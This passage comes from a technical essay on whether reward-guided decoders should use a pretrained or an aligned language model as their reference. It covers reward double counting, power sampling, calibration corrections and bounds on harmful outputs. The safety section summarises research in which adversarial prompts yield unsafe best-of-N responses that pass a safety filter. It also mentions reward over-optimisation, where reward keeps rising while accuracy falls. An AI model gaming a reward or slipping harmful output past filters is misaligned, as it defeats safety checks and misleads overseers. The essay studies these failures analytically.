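p1(x) ∝ p0(x) exp(r1(x)/β1).

For simplicity this ignores the SFT stage in between. A decoder that uses p1 as its reference and tilts it by a reward r2 has the target

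p2(x) ∝ p1(x) exp(r2(x)/β2) ∝ p0(x) exp(r1(x)/β1 + r2(x)/β2).

The exponents add, so if r2 is the same reward as r1, the target is p0 tilted once with 1/β = 1/β1 + 1/β2. With equal penalties, this halves β and squares the likelihood. Applying the flag from the running example twice makes the likelihood of C 64 and raises its posterior from 47% to 88%, even though the checker has supplied no new information. In practice, r2 is often a reward model fitted to much the same kind of human comparisons as r1, so the two partly overlap.

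In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions with a web browser, first by SFT on human demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning against a reward model. They also tried best-of-N with the same reward model. Without best-of-N, reinforcement learning made people slightly more likely to prefer the answers, but adding it to best-of-N helped little. They suggest that this may be because both methods optimise the same reward model, which is easy to over-optimise, and because reinforcement learning lowers the policy's entropy, which gives best-of-N less varied answers to choose from. They started reinforcement learning from an SFT model, so the result favours an earlier checkpoint over a later one but doesn't show that p0 would have been better.

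Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) deliberately tilt an aligned model a second time in *Transfer Q*. One version of their decoder takes a DPO model and applies the reward it was already aligned with. They prove that the KL divergence from the original SFT model is at most (1/β1 + T/β2)·r_max, where T is the length of the response in tokens and r_max is the largest possible reward, so the strengths of the two tilts also add in the bound. GPT-4 rated the decoder's responses as good as or better than the DPO model's in 70% to 77% of comparisons on three set-ups. Counting the reward twice may therefore be harmless or even useful if the goal is only better-liked responses, but it is a fault if the output is supposed to be a posterior.

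The other version of their decoder handles an aligned model whose training reward differs from the target reward r. It removes the old reward as it adds the new one:

p_new(x) ∝ p1(x) exp((r(x) − r1(x))/β).

Subtracting r1 exactly removes the double counting when both tilts use the same β. In synthetic tests, a variant that skipped the subtraction performed worse. But r1 is seldom public. Chakraborty and colleagues recover it from the ratio of the aligned model's probabilities to the SFT model's, and anyone who has both models could tilt the SFT model directly. The aligned model is still useful to them for generating completions to estimate future reward, but it does not have to be the prior for that.

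### Is the second reward just another update?

A defender of the aligned model can reply that Bayesians routinely update twice, using the posterior from the first update as the prior for the second. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, require any sensible rule to give the same result whether it updates on two pieces of data in sequence or once on their summed losses. The addition of exponents above is an instance of that rule, with minus the reward as the loss, so the algebra is correct.

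The reply fails when the new data depend on the information behind the prior, because Bissiri and colleagues add the losses on the assumption that the two are independent. A unit test run on a program written by a chat model nearly meets this assumption, since the annotators who shaped the model mostly judged tone, clarity and apparent helpfulness, but a second preference model does not meet it. Many cases fall in between, because annotators also prefer correct answers when they can recognise them, so a correctness check partly repeats their judgments.

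In ordinary Bayesian inference, the probability model fixes the weight of the evidence, so counting it twice is a mistake. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) points out that in updates based on a loss, no such model fixes the scale, so the decision-maker must specify it. If β was a free choice to begin with, counting twice amounts to choosing a smaller β. This answers the objection to double counting for users who know the total, 1/β1 + 1/β2, but users of a commercial chat model know only the second term.

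Real training also only approximates p1. Optimisation stops early, and RLVR without a KL penalty has no β1 to put in the formula. The double count is therefore a tendency of uncertain size. This is a weak argument for using the aligned model, though, because a reference that isn't a known function of p0 and a reward is harder to correct than one that follows the formula.

### Reasoning from a sharpened pretrained model

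These arguments matter little unless pretrained models are strong enough to use. The best-known evidence that they are comes from *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025). Its method, power sampling, uses no reward. It is meant to draw whole responses from the pretrained model's distribution raised to a power γ and normalised. Karan and Du prove that this is different from lowering the temperature at each token.

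The algorithm writes a response in blocks of 192 tokens and makes ten attempts at revision after each new block. In each attempt, it picks a random position in the text so far and rewrites everything from there on, using the same model at a temperature of 1/γ. It then replaces the old version x with the new version x′ with probability

min{1, [p0(x′)^γ · q(x | x′)] / [p0(x)^γ · q(x′ | x)]},

where q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ from x. This is the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The normalising constant cancels in the ratio, so nobody has to compute it, and with enough revisions the text becomes a draw from the target. On MATH500, by the paper's estimate, the revisions multiply the number of generated tokens by about nine.

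Karan and Du compared the method, at γ = 4, with GRPO, a standard RLVR algorithm, which they ran on the MATH benchmark's training problems. MATH500 has 500 competition problems from the same benchmark, HumanEval has 164 programming tasks, and GPQA Diamond has 198 hard science questions. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 everyday requests, and its score is the percentage of responses that GPT-4-turbo prefers to its own, adjusted for length.

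| Model | Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Plain sampling | 0.496 | 0.329 | 0.278 | 1.61 |
| | Temperature 0.25 | 0.690 | 0.512 | 0.353 | 2.09 |
| | Power sampling | 0.748 | 0.573 | 0.389 | 2.88 |
| | GRPO | 0.785 | 0.537 | 0.399 | 2.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Plain sampling | 0.498 | 0.329 | 0.278 | 7.05 |
| | Temperature 0.25 | 0.628 | 0.524 | 0.303 | 5.29 |
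| | Power sampling | 0.706 | 0.622 | 0.318 | 8.59 |
| | GRPO | 0.740 | 0.561 | 0.354 | 7.62 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | Plain sampling | 0.400 | 0.213 | 0.273 | 14.82 |
| | Temperature 0.25 | 0.478 | 0.585 | 0.293 | 18.15 |
| | Power sampling | 0.508 | 0.732 | 0.364 | 17.65 |
| | GRPO | 0.406 | 0.134 | 0.359 | 16.74 |

On the two Qwen models, GRPO beats power sampling by 3 to 4 percentage points on MATH500, where it had trained on similar problems, and by 1 to 4 points on GPQA. Power sampling does better on HumanEval, by 4 to 6 points, and slightly better on AlpacaEval. Sampling at a low temperature achieves much of power sampling's gain over plain sampling, including 19 of the 25 points on MATH500 for the Qwen math model.

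The largest lead over GRPO, 60 points on HumanEval, comes from Phi-3.5-mini-instruct. Karan and Du call it a base model because their own GRPO run starts from it, but Microsoft had already trained it to follow instructions, so it is not a pretrained model in the sense used here. The GRPO run also lowered the model's code score below what plain sampling gave before the run. Only the Qwen rows bear on the choice of reference model.

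The pretrained model's biggest advantage is diversity. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, power sampling beats GRPO on pass@k for every k above 1, and at large k it matches the plain pretrained model while GRPO levels off. The pattern is weaker on HumanEval, where GRPO solves more tasks than plain sampling until k reaches 16. Karan and Du suspect this is because many different programs can pass the same tests. Diversity matters more for a decoder with a reward than for a single-shot sampler, because the decoder needs good alternatives to choose between.

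These results show that a pretrained model's probabilities rank responses well enough to come close to reinforcement learning on a single attempt, whatever else reinforcement learning may add. p0 also has a practical advantage, because the user sets the exponent, knows its value and can return it to 1, whereas the sharpening inside an aligned model has no such setting. The results do not support the argument from calibration, because an exponent of 4 would turn the running example's 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 into 0.94, 0.06 and less than 0.001, which are more extreme than the overconfident model's probabilities. Some sharpening may be justified on mathematical problems, where Nakkiran and colleagues found pretrained models underconfident after a chain of thought, but Karan and Du picked 4 because it gave the best accuracy.

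### What reward-guided decoders have used

Several SMC decoders have used pretrained models, though calibration was not the stated reason. In *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, Lew, Tan and colleagues (2023) framed constrained generation as posterior inference and built a library for steering LLaMA-family models. They wanted a new method because, they write, prompts alone often fail to control a model, even after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

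Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, used pretrained Llama models as the prior for generating data-science code, formal planning goals and drug-like molecules. They used Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct for translating questions into database queries. They list the model as part of each task's set-up, alongside the data and grammar, which suggests that the choice was practical.

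Their results give some support to the pretrained model as a prior. With ten particles, SMC raised the score from 0.063 to 0.419 on planning goals, from 0.132 to 0.577 on molecules and from 0.213 to 0.407 on code. They also pooled particles with the same meaning and correlated each result's posterior probability with its score. The correlation was 0.79 for planning goals, 0.83 for molecules and 0.37 for code, but it was also 0.81 for the database queries, where the prior was the aligned model. Correlation is much weaker than calibration, since a badly overconfident model can still give its best answers the most probability. The tasks differ too much to compare the two kinds of prior, and an experiment that tried both on the same task would be more informative.

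*Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison between reinforcement learning and a pretrained prior combined with a reward. It applied SMC, with Metropolis–Hastings revisions, to Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DeepSeek-Math-7B. On HumanEval the decoder scored 0.878, 0.854 and 0.781, while the GRPO versions of the same models scored 0.561, 0.537 and 0.524. On MATH500 it was clearly ahead on two models and level on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The comparison favors the decoder, which could run unit tests as it wrote programs and use a separate reward model on the mathematics, while the GRPO models had neither aid when answering. The paper also describes one of its two targets as a "power posterior", the prior raised to the power 4 and multiplied by the likelihood, which means the pretrained model's probabilities are heavily sharpened before they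 are used.

### Pretrained models and instructions

The obvious objection is that a pretrained model does not reliably do what a prompt asks. It was trained to continue text, and a plausible continuation of a question may be another question. In the AlpacaEval results above, the best score any method got from the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B was 8.59, while Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, a smaller model, scored 14.82 with plain sampling. The models come from different families, so alignment is not the only difference, but few people would choose the Qwen model as an assistant.

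In principle the reward can make up for this by giving low scores to responses in the wrong form, but the correction has to be large. If only one sample in a hundred attempts the task, the reward has to provide log 100 = 4.6 nats to bring such responses level with the rest, which is more than C needed under the overconfident prior in the running example. Sampling also becomes harder. Loula and colleagues cite a theorem that the number of particles needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the target and the proposal.

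The usual remedy is to put worked examples in the prompt. Five were enough to set the answer format in the multiple-choice tests by He and colleagues, and Nakkiran and colleagues also used five. For the molecule task, Loula and colleagues put 20 molecules in the prompt and asked for another. This works where a few examples can specify the form of the answer, which is also where the evidence for calibration is strongest. It is harder to write examples that teach a model to handle any request from any user over several turns. Examples also use up context, and their content can shift the distribution of answers as well as the format, so the prior comes to depend on which examples are chosen.

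A decoder can also use an aligned model as the SMC proposal, to write candidates in a usable form, and the pretrained model as the prior. This makes well-formed responses easier to find, but if the pretrained model assigns them low probability, the target still gives them little weight unless the reward or the prompt compensates.

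## The case for an aligned reference model

The argument from calibration matters most when the decoder can get close to its target, which it often can't do with only a few samples. Even if its probabilities are not calibrated, the reference still supplies the candidates that the decoder chooses between by reward, and it keeps the output close to its own behavior in whatever the reward does not score.

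Few authors make this case openly. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, complain that work on preference training has studied how to keep a model close to its reference but has taken the reference as given.

### Candidates on a small budget

If A is the right answer in the running example, a single draw from the overconfident model is right 84% of the time, compared with 60% for the pretrained model. More draws and a good reward would narrow that gap, and would favour the pretrained model on prompts where B or C is right.

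But the example favors the pretrained model by treating all its responses as usable answers. Suppose only 20% are usable and the rest continue the question or drift off topic, while the aligned model always answers. Each draw from the pretrained model then gives A with probability 0.12, and it takes 15 draws to match the aligned model's chance of producing A in one. Overconfidence lowers the probability of C by the largest factor, to 0.95% in the aligned model. Even so, the pretrained model produces C more often only if more than 9.5% of its responses are usable. The argument is much weaker when a few worked examples in the prompt make nearly all of the pretrained model's responses usable.

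Preference training also improves instruction following beyond what training on demonstrations achieves. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, applied DPO to two models that had already been through SFT. This raised the AlpacaEval 2.0 score from 7.57 to 16.25 for a version of Mistral-7B and from 8.50 to 10.46 for Tulu 2 7B.

### What the reward leaves open

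Like a hard constraint, a reward that depends only on correctness preserves the reference's relative probabilities among correct responses, so their tone, length and format come entirely from the reference, however small β is. With an aligned reference, the decoder returns correct answers in the style of a chat model, while with a pretrained one it returns web text that contains a correct answer. The designer could include tone, length and format in the reward, but would have to think of every such trait in advance.

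Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, show what can happen when the reference lacks an important trait. They used Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B as references after SFT on Alpaca, with no preference training. When best-of-N used only a helpfulness reward, the Llama model's selected responses were highly harmful. To reduce the harm, they subtract λ times a learned harm score from the reward and fit λ on a small set of prompts so that the average harm stays within a budget.

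This improved the balance between helpfulness and harm as measured by separate reward and cost models, although the judgments of a second judge, GPT-4o-mini, varied little with λ. A model fine-tuned for safety with RLHF had the best overall balance according to both kinds of judge. The experiment did not include that model as a reference, but the results suggest that harmlessness is easier to train into a model than to add during decoding.

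The evidence on how responses end supports this view less well. Liu, Liu and Cohan compared DPO with a variant that drops the reference from the loss. The average response length was 205 before training, 359 after DPO and 745 without the reference. Dropping the reference also lowered the score from 16.25 to 12.84. The reference therefore helps limit response length. But among tokens that appeared at least 100 times, DPO reduced the probability of the end-of-sequence token the most, and a smaller β made the reduction larger. Preference training thus weakened a behaviour that SFT had taught, so an SFT model may be a better reference for length than a DPO model. The comparison did not include a pretrained model.

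### Responses like those the reward model was trained on

Developers usually train reward models on comparisons between chat models' responses. A pretrained model's stray continuations look quite different from those responses, so a reward model has to extrapolate to score them. If those scores are unreliable, best-of-N may pick a strange response because its score is wrongly high.

This is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Chittepu and colleagues found that a decoder called ARGS produced less helpful output than the SFT model alone. They attribute this to ARGS scoring partial responses with a reward model trained on complete ones. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports a related problem in training models that take images. DPO with the base checkpoint as its reference converged slowly and had unstable gradients, because the reference did not match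 the preference data. Training was more stable after SFT on the preferred responses, but that step changed the starting model as well as the reference.

However, Markovic-Voronov and colleagues got good results on mathematics by combining pretrained models with a separate reward model. A worked solution probably looks much the same whether a pretrained or an aligned model writes it, so the mismatch may matter more for open-ended requests.

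An aligned reference does not make the reward model safe to optimise, either. In *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran best-of-N on the GSM8K word problems with three small models, at least two of them instruction-tuned. With one of their two reward models, average reward kept rising with N while accuracy peaked and then fell.

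### Access to pretrained models

In October 2026, Schweisthal and colleagues wrote that models accessed through an interface typically return sampled responses without token probabilities. Their example is a car manufacturer that wants to use customer feedback to improve an in-car assistant supplied by another company. The manufacturer can sample from the assistant but cannot access the pretrained model it was built on.

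The developers of some downloadable families, including Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, have released both versions, which allowed Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues to test six pairs of models. There seems to be no survey of how many developers still do this in late 2026.

Having only samples is less of a handicap than one might expect. If the decoder draws its candidates from the reference itself, the reference probability cancels from the importance weight:

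p\*(x)/p_ref(x) = exp(r(x)/β)/Z.

The decoder needs only the reward, since Z is the same for every response. For this situation, Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, build a method that samples a proposed next step from the model and accepts it with a probability that rises with the estimated future reward. If r/β lies between −B and B, the exact version can need up to exp(2B) proposals per step. They therefore learn acceptance thresholds that depend on the partial output, which reduces the number of proposals but introduces a small error. On a diffusion language model with a fixed prompt, this achieved about the same alignment as best-of-N with 20% to 40% fewer queries.

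The cancellation works only when the proposal and the reference are the same model. To sample from an aligned model p1 and use the pretrained model p0 as the prior, the decoder must multiply each weight by p0(x)/p1(x), which requires probabilities from both models. Someone who can only sample from an aligned model therefore ends up using that model as the prior.

### Experiments that change the reference

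The obvious test is to swap a pretrained reference for an aligned one while holding the reward and decoder fixed, but such experiments are scarce. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) used several references with one reward model on GSM8K, but to compare best-of-N with another selection method. Schweisthal and colleagues paired each of three references with each of two reward models to test their statistical estimates. Their references, Gemma-2-2B-IT, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-4B, come from different families, so comparing them reveals little about alignment.

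Research on DPO comes closer, because the reference plays the same part in the formula and a fixed set of preference labels replaces the fixed reward. Liu, Liu and Cohan trained each of their two SFT models with three references, and tried several values of β for each. The table gives the best AlpacaEval 2.0 scores.

| Model trained | Before DPO | Reference: the SFT model itself | Reference: Mistral-7B-Instruct | Reference: Llama 3 70B Instruct |
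|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (SFT) | 7.57 | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tulu 2 7B (SFT) | 8.50 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

A stronger aligned reference helped only when it was related to the model in training. Tulu 2 7B, which is based on Llama 2, did best with the Llama reference, but with the Mistral reference it ended up worse than before training. The best β was 0.01 or 0.02 when the SFT model was its own reference, and 1.0 with the stronger reference that suited each model. Training therefore worked best when a good reference had much more weight relative to the preference data.

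However, Mistral-7B-Instruct scores 20.55 by itself, almost the same as the model trained with it as the reference, so training may mostly have moved the SFT model towards its reference. A decoder would start from Mistral-7B-Instruct, the stronger model, and the experiment does not measure how much the reward would add to that model's score.

Two later studies varied the quality of the reference within one model family. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, trained Llama 3 8B models with a variant of DPO whose reference had already been through preference training. Replacing that reference with the ordinary one lowered the length-controlled AlpacaEval score from 34.7 to 29.3 for a model that started from SFT, and from 49.5 to 45.3 for one that started from Meta's Instruct version. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*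 (2026) degraded the reference by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. DPO on clean data then produced worse models, and the harm increased with the percentage used.

These results support treating the reference as an anchor, since both its good and bad traits carried over. They are weaker evidence for choosing between p0 and an aligned model, because the scores came from automated judges of general helpfulness and the less aligned reference was usually an SFT or instruction-tuned model. Few of the comparisons included a model that had only been pretrained.

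### Two bounds on harmful responses

Safety provides the most rigorous argument for an aligned reference. Let H be any set of harmful responses to a prompt, and let p_ref(H) be the probability that one sample from the reference falls in it. The tilted probability of H is the sum of p_ref(x)exp(r(x)/β) over H, divided by Z. If the reward always lies between r_min and r_max, the sum is at most p_ref(H)exp(r_max/β). Z is an average of exp(r/β) under the reference, so it is at least exp(r_min/β). Therefore

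p\*(H) ≤ p_ref(H) · exp((r_max − r_min)/β).

Best-of-N can return a harmful response only if at least one of its N draws is harmful. This happens with probability 1 − (1 − p_ref(H))^N, which is at most N · p_ref(H). *BOND* (2024) derives the exact distribution of best-of-N and finds that the same limit applies to each single response, which can become at most N times more likely than under the reference model.

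Suppose the aligned model gives a harmful response once in a million samples and the reward has a range of 5β. Since exp(5) is about 148, tilting can raise the probability of a harmful response to at most about 148 in a million, whatever errors the reward model makes. Best-of-N with N = 148 has the same limit.

Neither derivation requires the model to be calibrated. p_ref(H) is the frequency with which the model produces harmful responses when sampled, and it doesn't depend on whether the model's confidence in its answers is accurate. A developer can estimate it directly, although a rate this low requires many samples. About three million sampled responses to a prompt, none of them harmful, would show with 95% confidence that the rate for that prompt is below one in a million.

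Suppose a pretrained model gives a harmful response to the same prompt once in a thousand samples. A reward that mistakenly gives harmful responses the highest score and all others the lowest would raise this rate to 13%. A good reward would lower the original rate, but the same algebra limits the reduction to a factor of 148. That leaves at least 6.7 harmful responses per million, still more than the aligned model produced before any tilting. A hard filter can reduce the rate further if it detects the harmful responses.

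The bound on tilting is sensitive to β. Halving β in the example makes the range 10β and raises the bound from 0.015% to 2.2%. This bound also applies to the target distribution, so a decoder that only approximates the target can exceed it, whereas the bound for best-of-N applies to the procedure itself.

Most importantly, p_ref(H) has to be small for the given prompt, and under attack it often isn't. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, drew 256 responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each of 714 adversarial prompts. They removed the responses that a safety filter rejected and picked the remaining one that a reward model scored highest. With N = 1, a second classifier judged 9.1% of the returned responses unsafe. A bound of N times that rate exceeds 100% once N reaches 11, so it no longer rules anything out. At N = 256, with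 the same responses and filter, the unsafe share was 13.4% with one reward model and 6.8% with another.

Wachi and colleagues also show that the bound for best-of-N can't be improved in general. Their example has two possible outputs, and the unsafe one has probability ε, passes the filter and gets the higher reward. Best-of-N then returns it with probability exactly 1 − (1 − ε)^N. If ε is one in a million and N = 148, this is almost exactly 148 in a million.

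### The same limit on good responses

Defenders of the pretrained model can reply with the same inequality, because it holds whether or not H is harmful. If alignment has reduced the probability of an excellent response to one in a million, a reward with a range of 5β can't raise it above 1.5 in ten thousand. An aligned reference model therefore limits the probability of every response that training made rare, including those made rare by accident.

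Cha and Cho make this objection about references that have lost part of their range through distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger model's output. In a simulation with clusters of points, they rewarded one rare cluster. Preference training from a reference with six clusters earned more reward, and varied less between runs, than training from a compressed version with three or four. They found the same pattern using two small language models as references, but these also differed in size (360 million and 135 million parameters), and the reward favoured text to which the larger model already assigned high probability. The simulation is therefore better evidence about rare good responses than the language-model experiment, and neither compares a pretrained reference with an aligned one.

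Preference training doesn't reliably make good responses the most probable, either. Yuan and colleagues measured how often Llama 3 8B models gave the rejected response in a training pair a higher probability than the preferred one. Stronger references did so less often, but even the preference-trained one did so in about 45% of pairs. The reward may be too weak to reverse such a ranking. In the data that *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* examined, the reward term r/β shifted the log-odds between two responses by 0.20 on average, while the reference's log-odds had a standard deviation of 46.69.

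In *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) respond by using the aligned model to select candidate tokens but not as a prior. At each step, their decoder keeps the tokens whose probability under a DPO model is at least a set fraction of the top token's. It then picks the one whose probability DPO raised most relative to the SFT model. Across six datasets and four models, its output beat the DPO model's most likely continuation in 60% to 99% of comparisons. This method avoids the reference's preferences among plausible tokens, but it completely excludes tokens below the threshold, whereas a prior would only make them less likely.

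## The case for correcting an aligned model's probabilities

If the pretrained model has the better probabilities and the aligned model writes the better responses, a decoder could keep the aligned model as its reference and correct the probabilities. In the running example, raising the overconfident model's 0.842, 0.149 and 0.0095 to the power 1/2.5, or 0.4, and normalising restores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and C's posterior on the flagged prompts returns to 47%. This works only because a single exponent produced the overconfidence in the example, and real training may change the probabilities in less uniform ways.

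Most available methods for correcting the probabilities come from research on reporting confidence to users, which seldom mentions reward-guided decoding. The case for using these methods to build a prior is mostly inferred from how they change the probabilities.

### One temperature for everything

Temperature scaling applies a single temperature τ to every question. The user fits τ by minimising log-loss on questions with known answers. The options stay in the same order, so accuracy does not change. In 2022, a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected the probabilities of Anthropic's RLHF policy.

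Known answers can be expensive to collect, for instance in medicine. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the pretrained model's probabilities instead. Its method, DACA, chooses the temperature τ that brings the aligned model's option probabilities closest, in KL divergence, to those of the pretrained model. DACA uses only questions on which both models prefer the same option, because including the others would raise the fitted τ for every question. Suppose the pretrained model gives A 40% and B 60%, while the aligned model gives A 90%. A stays ahead of B at every finite temperature, so the closest possible match is 50–50, which requires an infinite temperature.

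With one temperature per MMLU subject, DACA reduced the average ECE of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct from 0.237 to 0.086, slightly below the 0.098 from temperature scaling with known answers. The pretrained model can come from a different family than the model being corrected. Using the pretrained Gemma-3-12B, DACA lowered GPT-4o's ECE from 0.212 to 0.070 on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance-exam questions.

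*SupportCal* (Luo, Lin et al., 2026) puts the disagreements back in, but gives them little weight when pretrained models offer little support for the aligned model's answer. Across 12 aligned models on MedMCQA, the average ECE was 0.319 without correction, 0.067 with DACA and 0.051 with its method. In a wider pool of models, the pretrained and aligned versions preferred different options on a median of 28.9% of MedMCQA questions and 46.7% of questions in MathQA, a set of math word problems.

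No temperature can reverse those disagreements, so these methods do not recover the pretrained prior. They make the aligned model's confidence in its top answer match its accuracy, which may be the better aim where alignment has improved the answers. But the usual ECE measures calibration only for the top answer. In the running example, a model that gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.01 and 0.39 would have an ECE of zero, although B is right three times as often as C. A decoder that uses the model as a prior also needs accurate odds between B and C.

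### A temperature for each token

A model chooses among a few letters when it answers a multiple-choice question, but among tens of thousands of tokens at every step when it writes free text. Suppose it gives the obvious next token a probability of 0.99 and spreads the remaining 0.01 evenly over 1,000 unsuitable ones. At a temperature of 2.5, the obvious token's probability drops to 0.09, so a temperature that corrects the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions can ruin the free text it writes.

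In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) add one transformer layer that reads the model's internal state and predicts a separate temperature for each token. Training it requires access to that internal state and an ordinary SFT dataset, here Alpaca with responses by GPT-4. The loss rewards confidence in the model's top token when it matches the dataset, and pushes the whole distribution towards uniform when it doesn't.

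For Llama-2-7b-Chat, a single temperature fitted to the same dataset lowered the ECE on MMLU only from 0.298 to 0.270, while the adaptive version lowered it to 0.125. On TriviaQA, the ECE was 0.221 without correction, 0.187 with a single temperature and 0.069 with the adaptive version. On TruthfulQA, the corresponding figures were 0.507, 0.492 and 0.197. Xie and colleagues suggest that a single temperature does little because the tokens that carry facts are a small part of any text. The gains were less consistent on other models. For Qwen-7b-Chat on TriviaQA, the ECE fell only from 0.272 to 0.254. For Llama-2-13b-Chat on the same questions, the adaptive version had a slightly lower ECE than a single temperature (0.061 against 0.065) but a worse Brier score (0.200 against 0.185).

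The method's loss is a weakness for building a prior, because when the top token is wrong, the loss doesn't depend on which token was right. The extra layer therefore learns little about the odds among the alternatives. Also, Xie and colleagues measured confidence on answers the original model had written, so their results don't show how text sampled at the new temperatures would read.

### Retraining with a calibration term

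Adjusting the temperature cannot correct a wrong ranking, but further training can. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) first ask when this is possible without losing accuracy. Their threshold is the highest accuracy that current architectures and training can reach with zero calibration error. A model below the threshold is in the calibratable regime, where it can reach zero calibration error without losing accuracy. A model above it is in the non-calibratable regime, where zero calibration error is by definition impossible at its current accuracy, so the developer has to trade accuracy against calibration.

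Xiao and colleagues also give a bound on calibration error. Their target calibration error is the average gap, per option, between a model's probabilities and those of the threshold model, and the ECE computed over all options cannot exceed it. For any accuracy, there is a model whose target error is at most twice the difference between that accuracy and the threshold. If the threshold were 60%, some model with 50% accuracy would have an error of at most 0.2. Nobody knows the threshold for a real architecture, which they list as an open question, so the regimes are more useful for explaining results than for predicting them.

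Their algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Sort the training questions into bins by the model's confidence in its top option.
2. Compute the accuracy in each bin and make it the target probability for the top option. A formula based on the model's own probabilities divides the rest among the other options.
3. Train the model to minimise log-loss on the correct answers plus λ times the mean squared gap between its option probabilities and the targets.

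The training data were 3,000 questions from MMLU, MedMCQA and OpenBookQA. CFT trains the model to predict only the answer letters. Adding the calibration term made little difference here, so the reported CFT results leave it out (λ = 0). RCFT also trains the model to predict the question text, and uses λ = 1. The table gives results on new questions from the same three sets.

| Model | ECE, aligned | ECE, temperature | ECE, CFT | ECE, RCFT | Accuracy, aligned | Accuracy, CFT | Accuracy, RCFT |
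|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu (DPO) | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.090 | 0.623 | 0.641 | 0.834 |
| Vicuna-7B (RLHF) | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.047 | 0.434 | 0.448 | 0.602 |
| Olmo 2 7B (DPO) | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.099 | 0.621 | 0.661 | 0.851 |
| Mistral-7B (DPO) | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.098 | 0.633 | 0.651 | 0.830 |

CFT has the lowest ECE for every model, without any calibration term. This is expected from the log-loss argument, since CFT minimizes log-loss on questions like those in the test. RCFT is much more accurate than CFT on these sets, but was only about as accurate on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions outside the training data. On that set, CFT's ECE was clearly lower than temperature scaling's for two models, about equal for one and slightly higher for Vicuna.

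Xiao and colleagues also report class-wise ECE, which checks the probability of every option and is therefore more relevant to a prior. On the three training sets, temperature scaling had a lower class-wise ECE than CFT for all four models (0.034 against 0.058 for the Llama model). On ARC-Challenge, CFT had the lower error for three of the four.

Retraining did little harm to chat quality. The CFT models' win rate against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. But the method needs the model's weights and labelled answers, and all its calibration results are for multiple-choice letters, where a model can be well calibrated and still be overconfident when it writes an essay.

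### An exponent on the reference

A decoder can also leave the model alone and put the correction in its target distribution. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, do this by adding the reference model's own log-probability to the reward. In the notation used so far, the new reward is

r′(x) = r(x) + β(α − 1) log p_ref(x).

Substituting r′ for r in the formula for the reward-tilted distribution gives

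p_ref(x) exp(r′(x)/β) = p_ref(x) · p_ref(x)^(α−1) · exp(r(x)/β) = p_ref(x)^α exp(r(x)/β),

which still has to be normalised. With α = 1 this is the usual target. With α below 1 the decoder flattens the reference before it applies the reward, and with α above 1 it sharpens it. In the running example, α = 0.4 is the exact repair.

To approximate this target, the decoder draws N complete responses from p_ref and picks one at random, with probability proportional to

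p_ref(x)^(α−1) exp(r(x)/β).

The exponent is α − 1 because the candidates already occur in proportion to p_ref. The KL divergence between the target and the resulting distribution shrinks in proportion to 1/N. With α = 0.4 in the running example, a candidate with answer C gets 14.7 times the weight of one with answer A before the reward is applied. But the decoder can only reweight candidates it has drawn, and 86% of sets of 16 candidates from the overconfident model contain no C.

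Flattening also raises the probability of every other rare response. Suppose an aligned model gives one harmful response a probability of one in a million and nearly all the rest to a single harmless one. With α = 0.4, the harmful response's probability rises to 0.4%, which undoes much of the safety advantage of an aligned reference. Choosing among N candidates limits the damage. The decoder can return only a response it drew, so the probability of returning the harmful one is still at most N times its original probability.

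Wang and colleagues extend the formula to several models. Each model or reward contributes a score with its own weight, which can be negative. They call the result a sharpened logarithmic opinion pool, or SLOP. To set the weights, they take a small set of prompts, score the candidates with the true reward, and use gradient ascent to maximize the expected true reward.

Wang and colleagues call this step calibration, but it tunes the weights for task reward rather than to make probabilities match frequencies. The two aims can conflict. In the running example without a checker, matching the frequencies requires α = 0.4, but accuracy keeps rising as α grows without limit. Wang and colleagues note that the best weights can be infinite.

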